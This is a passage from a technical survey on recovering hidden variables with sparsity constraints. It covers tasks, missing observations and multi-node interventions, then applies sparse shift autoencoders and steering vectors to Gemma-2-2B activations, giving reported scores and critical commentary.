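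In the two-ball example, the normalised penalty is much lower for the true positions than for the mixture. After scaling all coordinates to variance one, predicting z₁ takes a total absolute weight of 1 with the true variables and √10 + √5, or about 5.4, with the mixture. For z₂, the totals are about 1.4 and 7.6. If every task used a single variable, the penalty would always favour the true variables, because the standard deviation of a weighted sum of variance-one coordinates is at most the sum of the absolute weights. It equals that sum only if the weighted sum uses one coordinate, or several that are perfectly correlated.

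Tasks that use several variables can cause this method to give a wrong result. For example, suppose the balls are independent with variance 1. Half of the tasks use one ball with weight 1, and the other half use both balls with weights that vary slightly around 1.

| Coordinates | Average number of weights | Average total absolute weight |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 2 | about 1.41 |

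Counting nonzero weights favours the true positions, but summing absolute weights favours the mixture. The theorem uses the count and the practical method uses the sum, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method recovers the true positions. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same gap in a related method, although in its tests the penalty worked almost as well as an exact count.

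Another gap is that the theory assumes infinitely many tasks, while a learner has only finitely many. If the weight vectors of all the tasks are the columns of one sparse matrix, the learner sees that matrix multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied this problem for random sparse matrices without noise. In the terms used here, they proved that counting nonzero weights is almost certainly enough to determine the variables up to order and scale once the number of tasks exceeds a constant times d log d.

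Their guarantee is much weaker for their practical algorithm, which minimises absolute values. The number of tasks must grow like d² log² d, and each task may use at most a constant times √d variables. Algorithms of this type usually fail when tasks use many more than that. Lachapelle and colleagues use a different training method, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but they suggest that replacing the count with a penalty can require many more tasks, each using far fewer variables.

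### Tests on 3D Shapes

Lachapelle and colleagues also used 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of a coloured object in a simple room, to test the second step. Six variables determine each picture: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each task had 50 pictures and used each variable with probability one half. The weights of the active variables were Gaussian, and new tasks were generated continuously during training.

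Lachapelle and colleagues compared Lasso predictors, ridge regression, and ICA applied to the representation from ridge regression. Without the ridge penalty, the third method is the earlier one by Ahuja and colleagues. Lachapelle and colleagues also visually inspected the four example representations in the next table.

| Predictors | Correlation between variables | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.63 |
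| Lasso | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ridge | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Lasso | 0.9 | 0.96 |

Changing one variable in the picture changed one learned coordinate in the Lasso representation with an MCC of 0.99, but several in the representation with an MCC of 0.63. The ridge representation's higher score does not necessarily mean that ridge regression separated any of the variables, since correlation between the true variables also raises the MCC of a mixture.

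Lachapelle and colleagues varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99. Lasso did at least as well as the other methods throughout and remained accurate at high correlations. ICA got much worse as the correlation grew. They also added noise to the variables' values, which otherwise lie on a regular grid. With a correlation of 0.9, this noise made ICA worse but had no effect on Lasso.

Lasso reached a high MCC only for some penalty strengths, and Lachapelle and colleagues chose the best ones using the true variables. When those variables are unknown, prediction error is not a reliable way to choose, because a mixture of them can predict just as well. They leave this problem open. Moving the penalty from the inner problem to the outer one gave very similar scores.

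### Breaking the active-set condition

In another experiment, Lachapelle and colleagues divided the six variables into fixed blocks, and each task used all the variables in one block and no others. With blocks of two, the active sets were {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. They also tried two blocks of three and a single block of six, where every task used every variable.

The representation stayed close to linearly equivalent to the true variables in all three cases. This fits the theory, since linear equivalence does not depend on the active-set condition. But the Lasso method's MCC fell, and with a single block it was lower than ridge regression's.

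With blocks of two, the MCC remained fairly high. Lachapelle and colleagues count this as robustness to a mild violation, but the MCC can be high even when the variables within each block remain mixed. Randomly rotating two uncorrelated variables gives an average MCC of about 0.90. The Gaussian weights within a block also have the same distribution after any rotation, so they contained no information that could separate the pair.

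The method did almost as well as before when the weights came from a Laplace distribution, which gives many values near zero and a few large ones, but none exactly zero. Every task then uses every variable, so the active-set condition fails, but the penalty still favours the true variables because most of the total weight in a task falls on a few of them. Another explanation is that the weights were independent and non-Gaussian, so they met ICA's assumptions even when the variables did not. The weights of different variables were also independent in the main experiments. The theorem does not require this, and the experiments provide little evidence about tasks in which some variables tend to appear together but not always.

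Lachapelle and colleagues also trained sparse classifiers on *mini*ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with five examples per class. Classifiers that ignored some of the 16,000 coordinates were about as accurate as those that used all of them. This shows that sparsity need not reduce accuracy, but not that the coordinates are separate variables, because the true variables of the photographs are unknown.

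### When the number of variables is unknown

The theorem assumes the representation has exactly as many coordinates as there are true variables. With spare coordinates, the learner can store two copies of ball 1's position and use one copy in some tasks and the other in the rest. Each task still needs only one weight for ball 1, so the duplicate doesn't increase a penalty on the weights.

Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, add a second penalty to encourage tasks to share coordinates. They average the absolute weights over the tasks and penalise the entropy of these averages, which is low when a few coordinates have most of the weight.

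They tested this on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, with three true variables and six learned coordinates. The score in the next table, DCI, reaches its maximum of 100 when each learned coordinate relates to only one true variable.

| Penalties | DCI |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 |
| Sparsity | 71.9 |
| Sparsity and moderate sharing | 98.8 |
| Sparsity and strong sharing | 30.5 |

On 3D Shapes, adding the sharing penalty raised the score from 67.0 to 95.9. If the penalty is too strong, different variables collapse into the same few coordinates, so its strength is another setting to choose.

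Fumero and colleagues attribute the lower scores with sparsity alone to split and duplicated coordinates. The dSprites tasks may also have lowered the scores. Every task used the same variable plus one of the other two. Because no task left that variable out, the active-set condition failed. The experiment therefore does not show how well sparsity alone would have done with spare coordinates and suitable tasks.

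### When only a rotation remains

If the first step leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection, it is enough that no two variables appear in exactly the same set of tasks. This condition is weaker than the active-set condition because it allows one variable to appear only in tasks where another also appears.

In the earlier example, each task uses either ball 1 alone or both balls. Replacing ball 2's position with the gap between the balls kept the weights equally sparse, but this replacement is not a rotation. A rotation that mixes some of ball 1's position into the second coordinate must also mix some of ball 2's position into the first. The tasks that use only ball 1 would then need two weights instead of one, so counting weights would rule out that rotation.

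Zheng and colleagues prove the general result for a different source of sparsity, which requires no tasks. They look at which observed numbers each hidden variable affects, which they call the variable's footprint. Their method estimates how the observations depend on the representation and then searches for the rotation that makes this dependence sparsest. The theorem requires different footprints for different variables and, as before, no exact cancellation.

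In simulations where the footprints were nested inside one another, the method recovered the variables almost perfectly, while ICA failed because the variables were Gaussian. When two variables had identical footprints, the method separated them from the other variables but not from each other, as the theory predicts.

The two balls satisfy neither requirement. Whitening a representation leaves only a rotation to undo if the true variables are uncorrelated, but the balls' positions are correlated. Every rotation of the whitened representation gives uncorrelated variables, so a search over rotations could not recover the positions. And if either ball can reach any part of the box, both balls affect the same set of pixels, namely all of them.

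## Undoing the mixing when variables are missing or several are intervened on

Sparsity can also come from sources other than prediction tasks. In some datasets, each observation shows only some of the hidden variables. In others, each experiment holds several variables constant at once. We can recover the unmixing matrix from either kind of data if the active-set condition holds.

### Observations that show only some variables

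Xu and colleagues give the example of a fixed camera that photographs a car park once a day. The hidden variables are the positions of the cars, but some cars are absent on any given day. The learner has only the pictures, with no list of the cars in each. A missing variable takes a fixed value, here zero, so the active set of a picture is the set of cars it shows.

Hiding a variable is different from intervening on it. If ball 1 is out of view, it still influences where ball 2 lands, so the variance of ball 2's position remains 2. Holding ball 1 in place would reduce that variance to 1.

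Suppose each ball is visible in half of the pictures, independently of the other. The table counts the nonzero entries in three representations.

| Visible | True positions | Mixture (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂) | Position and gap (z₁, z₂ − z₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ball 1 only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ball 2 only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The true positions have the lowest average, so a search for the sparsest representation finds them and rejects the gap between the balls.

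Xu and colleagues prove this for any number of variables when the mixing function is linear and one-to-one. If a linear encoder allows perfect reconstruction, and its output has no more nonzero entries on average than the true variables, it recovers those variables up to order and scale. The theorem requires the active-set condition, and the visible variables must have a joint density within each active set, which rules out exact cancellation. Otherwise the variables can have any distribution and any causal relations. Whether a variable is visible can depend on its value, as when a car drives out of the frame.

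In practice, Xu and colleagues limit the average absolute value of the representation instead of counting its nonzero entries. In simulations with half of the variables visible, the MCC was at least 0.98 for up to 20 variables but only 0.71 for 40. With 10 variables and an average of three causal arrows per variable, the MCC was 0.79 for linear causal models and nearly 1 for nonlinear ones. The theorem covers all these cases, so the errors must come from the penalty, the optimisation or the finite sample.

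Causal links between variables can raise the MCC of a mixture, so Xu and colleagues also tested the trained encoders on independent variables. The scores changed little. The largest drops were for dense linear models, from 0.79 to 0.74 with Gaussian noise and from 0.83 to 0.78 with exponential noise.

### Why sparsity needs a linear mixture

Xu and colleagues give a counterexample for nonlinear mixing. Two independent standard Gaussian variables are each visible half of the time, and the observations are

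x₁ = 2 sinh(z₁/√2) · cosh(z₂/√2)
x₂ = 2 sinh(z₂/√2) · cosh(z₁/√2).

Sinh is zero only at zero, and cosh is never zero, so x₁ is zero exactly when z₁ is zero, and x₂ is zero exactly when z₂ is zero. A learner can therefore use x as the representation, which gives perfect reconstruction and is exactly as sparse as the true variables. But each coordinate of x depends on both z₁ and z₂. With z₁ = 1, for example, x₁ rises from about 1.5 to 3.3 as z₂ goes from 0 to 2.

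When only one variable is visible, this representation looks correct because each coordinate responds to a single variable. The mixing appears only when both variables are visible. This cannot happen with a linear mixture, because a matrix's effect on two variables together is the sum of its effects on each one alone. The second step can therefore rely on sparsity only if the first step has produced a linear mixture.

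### Gaussian variables and known groups

For a nonlinear mixing function, Xu and colleagues obtain the linear mixture from four assumptions:

- The mixing function is continuous, one-to-one and piecewise linear.
- The causal variables follow a single Gaussian distribution before any of them are hidden.
- Which variables are missing does not depend on their values.
- The learner knows which observations have the same variables missing, though not which variables those are.

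The learner has to reconstruct the observations perfectly with a representation that is Gaussian within each group. The proof then has three steps:

1. Within a group, the visible variables are Gaussian and the missing ones are constant. The learned representation is Gaussian too. A continuous, one-to-one, piecewise linear map between the two must be affine within the group.
2. All the groups contain the point where every variable is zero, so their affine maps agree there. Two groups that share a visible variable must also treat it in the same way. The separate maps therefore combine into one linear map for all the data.
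3. Sparsity reduces this linear map to order and scale.

Step 1 resembles the argument of Kivva and colleagues for Gaussian mixtures, but their proof relies on densities. A Gaussian with constant coordinates lies in a flat slice of the space, so it has no density on the whole space. Xu and colleagues therefore had to extend the result to such "degenerate" distributions.

Making the representation Gaussian during training is hard. Xu and colleagues penalised each coordinate if its skewness, a measure of asymmetry, or its kurtosis differed from a Gaussian's. They compared this method with a version that was also given information on which variables were missing from each observation. The table gives the average MCC for a mixing network with ten hidden layers.

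| Hidden variables | Groups known | Missing variables also known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The method failed when only the groups were known. Its representations were still far from Gaussian, so it had not met the theorem's conditions. Scores improved when the value assigned to missing variables was further from their usual values. At ten standard deviations from the mean, the version with the extra information reached 0.98 for 10 variables, but the ordinary method only 0.41.

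The results on images were better. For pictures with two, five or eight balls, the MCC was between 0.93 and 0.96 when balls could disappear, and between 0.90 and 0.95 when all the balls stayed visible but single coordinates were sometimes held at a fixed value. On computer-drawn objects with ten hidden variables, such as colours and the positions of spotlights, the MCC averaged 0.83. Xu and colleagues sampled the positions of different balls independently, and they also sampled the ten variables of the drawn objects independently. These tests therefore provide little evidence about objects that influence one another.

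The balls that could disappear moved only horizontally. If they had also moved vertically, each ball's two coordinates would have vanished together, violating the active-set condition. Each car's two coordinates do vanish together in the car park, so there the method could at best separate the cars from one another, not the two coordinates of each car.

### Doing without the group labels

Sorting the pictures by which cars are visible already solves part of the problem. *Identifiability of Potentially Degenerate Gaussian Mixture Models With Piecewise Affine Mixing* (Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane, 2026) removes the need to sort them first. It treats the hidden variables as a Gaussian mixture in which some components may be degenerate. Each set of visible variables then corresponds to one or more components, and the method does not require labels showing which component produced each observation.

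The new theorem also drops the assumption of a single Gaussian, so the visible cars can have different average positions and correlations depending on which other cars are present. To recover the variables up to order and scale, it uses sparsity instead of the independence within components that Kivva and colleagues needed.

The learner must reconstruct the data perfectly with a representation that also follows a Gaussian mixture. How much it recovers depends on the remaining assumptions. Each row of the table adds assumptions to those in the rows above it.

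| Assumption | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|
| Overlapping components of equal dimension are distinguishable where they meet | The variables up to a separate affine map for each component |
| All components meet at one point and use axes from one shared set | The variables up to a single affine map |
| These axes are the true variables, missing values are zero, the active-set condition holds, and the representation is as sparse as the truth | The variables up to order and scale |

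The first assumption replaces the group labels. Suppose there are three balls, every picture shows exactly one of them, and there are no group labels. The balls appear equally often, and their positions have the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero, which is also the value for a missing ball. A learner could then use its first coordinate for ball 1 when ball 1 is left of centre and for ball 2 when ball 2 is right of centre, and its second coordinate for the opposite cases. Every coordinate would still have the right Gaussian distribution, and every picture would still have one nonzero entry. Group labels would rule this out, because the representation of the pictures of ball 1 would not be Gaussian.

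This cannot happen if zero lies a different number of standard deviations from each ball's mean, because the halves no longer fit together. Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane prove that the problematic cases have measure zero, so a randomly chosen mixture almost never has this problem.

The training method carries out the two steps separately. It first trains an autoencoder, then freezes it and fits an affine encoder to its output, with a limit on the average absolute values. The table shows results for simulated causal models in which half of the variables were missing from each observation.

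| Hidden variables | R² after step 1 | MCC after step 1 | MCC after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

Without the sparsity limit, the MCC after the second step was between 0.36 and 0.57. On the same data, the 2024 method scored 0.91 to 0.98 when its input included which variables were missing, so the new method with the limit did about as well with less information.

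These scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 paper, because the mixing functions here were closer to linear. Both papers used leaky ReLU units, which become linear when the slope for negative inputs is 1. The 2024 paper used a slope of 0.2, and the later study used slopes between 0.5 and 1.5. The later study also chose its settings using the true variables. Its MCC for 10 variables fell from 0.97 to 0.50 when the limit on absolute values was too loose.

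The method did poorly when each observation contained only one of 10 variables, with an R² of 0.75 and an MCC of 0.45. Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane suggest that fewer visible variables leave more ways to arrange the representation. This setting also resembles the three-ball example, because each missing variable took its mean value.

With that value three standard deviations from the mean, R² was still 0.96 but the MCC fell to 0.49. In principle, a constant shift would turn the missing value back into zero. But the method normalises each coordinate to have a mean of zero, which may prevent it from finding the right shift.

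In a test on images of up to six balls, each ball sometimes stayed at a fixed position, so both of its coordinates became constant together. As expected, the method separated the balls but not each ball's two coordinates. With four balls, each learned coordinate was related to the position of only one ball, with an R² between 0.79 and 0.99.

### Interventions on several variables at once

The methods for single-variable interventions fail if an experiment intervenes on several variables at once, as a drug with side effects might. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, handle such experiments if the mixing is linear and each intervention holds its targets constant. An environment's active set is the set of variables that still vary in it.

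Their example adds a third variable to the two balls:

z₁ = u₁
z₂ = z₁ + u₂
z₃ = z₁ + z₂ + u₃

The learner sees the mixture

ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ + z₃
ẑ₂ = z₁ − z₂ + z₃
ẑ₃ = z₁ + z₂ − z₃

in three environments.

| Environment | Held constant | True variables that vary | Mixed coordinates that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | z₁ = 1, z₃ = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | z₂ = 1, z₃ = 3 | 1 | 3 |

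In environment 1, for example, the mixed coordinates are 4 + u₃, 2 + u₃ and −u₃, so they all vary with the same noise term, u₃.

Bing and colleagues count the coordinates with nonzero variance in each environment and look for the linear transformation with the lowest average count. If the active-set condition holds, any transformation whose average count is no higher than that of the true one recovers the variables up to order and scale. The proof is the same as for prediction tasks, with "varies" in place of "is nonzero".

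Exact cancellation is impossible here as long as every variable has its own noise. In any weighted sum of varying variables, the last one in the causal order contains a noise term that the others lack, so the sum also varies. The theorem therefore places no other restriction on the causal model. It also does not require a dataset without interventions or a list of the intervention targets.

The three-variable example also shows how overlapping interventions isolate a single variable. In environment 1, every combination of z₁ and z₂ is constant, so this dataset alone cannot separate them. In environment 2, every combination of z₁ and z₃ is constant, so only multiples of z₁ are constant in both. In the mixed coordinates, one such multiple is ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ = 2z₁, which equals 2 in both environments.

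### How many environments are enough

Single-variable interventions require d environments for d variables. Bing and colleagues point out that 2⌈log d⌉ can suffice if the experimenter is free to choose several targets at once. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but it should be 2, as the following design shows:

1. Give each variable a different binary label. For eight variables, the labels run from 000 to 111.
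2. For each digit, create two environments. In one, hold constant all the variables with a 1 in that position, and in the other, all those with a 0.

The labels of any two variables differ in at least one binary digit. One of the two environments for that digit holds the first variable constant and leaves the second free, and the other does the reverse, as the active-set condition requires. Labels for d variables need ⌈log₂ d⌉ digits, so the total is 2⌈log₂ d⌉ environments, or six for eight variables.

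Fewer environments can be enough, although Bing and colleagues describe this number as a minimum. Their example uses three environments for three variables, while the formula gives four. If we list the environments that hold each variable constant, the active-set condition requires that no variable's list contain another's. By a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, m environments allow at most C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) such lists, so the exact minimum is the smallest m for which this bound is at least the number of variables.

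| Variables | Single-variable interventions | 2⌈log₂ d⌉ | Smallest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 13 |

The table also confirms that the formula does not work with natural logarithms, which would give only four environments for seven variables.

The saving depends on holding many variables constant at once, about half of them in the binary design. It does not apply to experiments where the researcher cannot choose the targets.

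### Tests of multi-variable interventions

A count has no useful gradient, so Bing and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function of the variances. Other terms in the training objective keep the unmixing matrix from shrinking to zero and discourage solutions in which an environment has no varying coordinate or a coordinate never varies.

Another term uses a table of the variances, with one row per environment and one column per learned coordinate. It favours tables in which whole diagonals are zero, where a diagonal that reaches one edge continues from the opposite edge.

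The experiments used environments that fit this pattern exactly. For each variable, Bing and colleagues created one environment that held all the others constant, so the correct table can have a single nonzero diagonal. They acknowledge that they tested only this class of interventions. These interventions make the problem especially easy, because when only one variable varies, the mixed coordinates all move along a single line whose direction is a column of L. A learner could get the whole mixing matrix from these directions without searching for sparsity. The experiments also had as many environments as variables, so they did not test whether the method works with fewer environments.

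In these environments, the MCC was almost perfect for 3, 6, 10 and 30 variables. The density of the causal graph made little difference. The method also separated independent Gaussian variables, which ICA cannot do. For two nonlinear causal models with six variables, the MCC was 0.96 and 0.97. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not assume linear causal relations.

With six variables, the method needed about 100,000 samples per environment, and its score levelled off at 200,000. Part of this may be due to the training procedure. Every run made 50 passes through the data in fixed-size batches, so larger datasets also meant more training steps. For exact linear mixtures like these, two different observations from an environment would be enough to find the line along which the coordinates move.

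## Applying the two steps to language model activations

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers want to find concepts in these activations, such as the language of a text or the model's tendency to refuse a request, and to change one concept without affecting the others. The two-step strategy suits this problem, but here researchers usually assume the result of the first step instead of proving it. They assume that training has already made the activations a linear mixture of concepts, which leaves only the second step, unmixing them.

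### The linear representation hypothesis

Let z contain the values of all the concepts in a text x, and let f(x) be the model's activations at some layer. Under the linear representation hypothesis,

f(x) = Az,

with the same matrix A for every text. Each column of A is the direction in which the activations move when one concept changes. If A is square and invertible, the activations are linearly equivalent to the concepts.

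Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish this claim from the claim that a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, can recover each concept. People often treat the two claims as the same. In the running example, the concepts' directions are the columns of L, (2, 1) and (1, 1), which are almost parallel. The probes are the rows of L⁻¹, (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's direction, so its output doesn't depend on that concept. Linear probes can therefore separate two concepts even when their directions are very similar.

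Much of the support for the hypothesis comes from experiments. Linear probes can detect sentiment and many other concepts in activations, and adding a vector to the activations can change a model's output. Theorems also give some support for the last layer, where models with the same next-token probabilities have linearly related representations. But these theorems only compare models with each other and don't relate their representations to human concepts.

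*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two limits of evidence from probes. A probe can score well by memorising each word's label, so researchers compare it with probes trained on random labels. A probe can also find a concept that the model never uses. To check for this, researchers have removed a concept's direction from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed.

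Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts such as animals or days of the week, covers flat subspaces of several dimensions and curved surfaces as well as single directions. If the seven days lay on a circle, for example, no single direction would lead from each day to the next.

### More concepts than dimensions

Activations typically have thousands of dimensions, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that there are many more concepts than that. The matrix A then has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. Suppose we add a third concept with direction (1, 0) to the running example. A text with only the first concept and a text with both the second and the third now have the same activations, (2, 1), so no method can distinguish the texts by their activations.

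According to the superposition hypothesis, language models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions. A space can hold only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites as evidence a study that extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the number of dimensions in the model's activations.

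Recovery is still possible if each text contains few concepts. Garg and colleagues consider m concepts, at most k of which are present in any text. Earlier results show that with a nonlinear decoder, the number of dimensions needs to grow only like k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that with linear probes, it must grow almost as fast as k² log m. Doubling the number of concepts per text therefore roughly doubles the dimensions required for a nonlinear decoder and quadruples those required for linear probes. So a model could satisfy the linear representation hypothesis even if linear probes can't read all its concepts.

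### Why a linear mixture is not enough for steering

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute one by averaging the differences in activations between paired prompts that differ in a single concept. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the ideal steering vector for concept k is the k-th column of A. Adding λ times this column to the activations Az gives A(z + λeₖ), where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so only concept k changes.

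Suppose a linear autoencoder has learned the mixture ẑ = Lz from the activations. To reconstruct the activations, its decoder must be AL⁻¹, whose columns combine several columns of A. Suppose also that the first concept in the running example is language, with higher values for French, and the second is gender, with higher values for feminine. The decoder's first column then moves a text one unit towards French and one unit towards masculine, just as raising ẑ₁ alone moved the two balls in opposite directions. The second column also changes both concepts.

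Both columns are useless for changing just one concept, even though the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. One remedy is to collect, for each concept, pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. This takes a lot of work, and people can do it only for concepts they have already thought of.

### Learning from differences between texts

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in several concepts, but the learner is not told which ones. One pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", where the description, colour and texture change but the shape and object stay the same.

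A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between the two texts' activations. A linear encoder turns this difference into a code, and a linear decoder reconstructs it from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero entries in the code. The practical version limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, as in the methods for prediction tasks. It also keeps every decoder column at length one, which fixes the scale.

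Taking differences eases the problem of too many concepts. If δ is the change in the concepts between the two texts, the difference in activations is Aδ. Concepts that stay the same within a pair drop out, even if they vary from one pair to another. Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, and let A_V be the matrix with only their columns of A. The method requires the columns of A_V to be linearly independent, which is possible if V has no more concepts than the activations have dimensions. In the three-concept example, a learner could recover changes in the first two concepts if the third never changed within a pair.

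This advantage depends on the choice of pairs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that two randomly chosen texts could form a pair. But across a large and varied collection of such pairs, almost every concept would change in at least one pair, so V could again contain more concepts than there are dimensions. The changes would also be less sparse.

### The two propositions

Proposition 1 describes what happens without the sparsity limit. It assumes the linear representation hypothesis, linearly independent columns in A_V, changes δ that vary in every direction, and a code with exactly one entry for each concept in V. Leaving out constant terms, the proof is short:

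1. Let R be the encoder's matrix and Q the decoder's. Perfect reconstruction means that QRA_V δ = A_V δ for every change δ that occurs.
2. The changes span the whole space, so QRA_V = A_V.
3. A_V loses no information about δ, so RA_V cannot lose any either. RA_V is square and therefore invertible. Calling it L, we get the code Lδ and the decoder Q = A_V L⁻¹.

The hypothesis already implies that the differences are linear in the concepts. The proposition adds only that a linear autoencoder can discard the unused dimensions without losing any of the changing concepts.

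Proposition 2 adds the sparsity limit, set to the average number of concepts that truly change. L then only reorders and rescales the concepts, by the sparsity argument of Lachapelle and colleagues, if the changes satisfy the active-set condition and have a density within each active set. Each decoder column is then a steering vector for a single concept, up to scale. The concepts can be statistically dependent, and all but one may change in every pair. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that if sentiment and topic always change together, the method will not recover them separately.

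The density requirement is hard to meet for concepts with only two values. One dataset for testing SSAEs contains equal numbers of word pairs that differ in gender, in language, or in both. In the listed examples where both change, such as "hen" and "coq" or "taureau" and "cow", the French word is always masculine and the English word feminine. If every switch had the same size, the sum of the gender and language coordinates would stay constant in these pairs. Replacing the language coordinate with this sum would leave the average number of nonzero entries at 4/3, so counting them could not identify the correct representation.

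### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions, with 3, 4 and 10 concepts. The MCC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for a linear autoencoder without the sparsity limit.

The experiments then used activations from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Four datasets consisted of 100 to 200 word pairs each, and four used existing collections of texts. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly, and Bias in Bios contains short biographies with the person's gender and profession. The sycophancy and refusal datasets contrast prompts that produce these behaviours with prompts that do not.

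The comparison included GemmaScope, a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders for this model, and linear probes, which used the concept labels. The table shows the MCC.

| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
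| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The largest advantage over GemmaScope is on the dataset with two correlated concepts: a switch between English and French, and a switch between English and German. Each pair is meant to change only one of them. Three other kinds of sparse autoencoder, which the researchers trained, scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The first two rows provide little evidence about unmixing, because those datasets have only one changing concept.

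The gains on existing text collections were smaller. On TruthfulQA and refusal, the SSAE was only 0.01 to 0.02 ahead of GemmaScope, and the refusal gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.04. The probes did better than the SSAE on all four collections, by a wide margin on three of them. An SSAE may still be useful without labels, but these results do not suggest that it can replace labels where they exist.

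The large advantage for correlated concepts also did not appear in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, where the SSAE scored 0.71 and a published sparse autoencoder scored 0.70. On the sycophancy data, the SSAE scored 0.43, the lowest of any method.

### Steering and the length of the code

To measure steering accuracy, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared each steering vector with the actual difference in activations between new texts that differed in one concept. The score was the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. SSAEs generally did better than the other methods, especially when several concepts changed or the concepts were correlated. An SSAE vector that was learned from words for occupations and switched them from English to French also worked on words for household objects. On the household words, vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did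 no better than simple baselines.

Another experiment added a gender vector while Gemma continued sentences such as "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to". At strength 0.5, all three continuations used "he" or "his". At strength 1, one switched to "her", and at strength 2, all three were feminine. At strength 5, one continuation was masculine again and another began in Japanese. So a vector that changes one concept at moderate strength can have other effects at higher strength.

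Across different methods, a higher MCC usually went with more accurate steering. But when the researchers made the SSAE's code longer than the number of changing concepts, the MCC fell and steering accuracy rose. The MCC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four word-pair datasets, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

Duplicated coordinates could explain the lower MCC. Suppose a longer code represents a concept with one coordinate in a random half of the pairs and with another coordinate in the rest. If the concept's changes average zero, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.71 with it, yet both decoder columns can point in exactly the right direction. The MCC is computed from the coordinates, but steering uses the decoder columns, so a low MCC need not mean poor steering vectors. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues leave open whether the lower MCC reflects more mixing.

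A vector can have high cosine similarity to the actual difference in activations and still change more than one concept. If translating a word into French also tends to change its length or formality, the actual difference includes those changes, so a vector that reproduces them scores higher than one that changes only the language.

The main experiments used a code as long as the activation vector because the number of concepts in real texts is unknown. Proposition 2 does not cover this case. To choose the sparsity limit without concept labels, the researchers trained with several random seeds and looked for settings under which the runs agreed.

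### Ordinary sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs single activations instead of differences between activations. Its code is usually much longer than the activation vector and has few nonzero entries. The columns of its decoder form a "dictionary" of directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from a sparse code, but this alone does not guarantee that the directions correspond to concepts.

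*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same SAE twice can produce different concepts. It defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs on infinite data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. An SAE that fails this test cannot reliably find the true concepts, but one that passes could still be wrong, since the runs could converge on the same wrong directions. Readable features don't prove that an SAE has found the true concepts either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites evidence that automatically generated explanations can score well even on random structure.

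The guarantees for classical dictionary learning require the directions to be nearly perpendicular, a property known as low coherence. Otherwise, different sparse combinations can produce the same activations, as in the example with the directions (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models.

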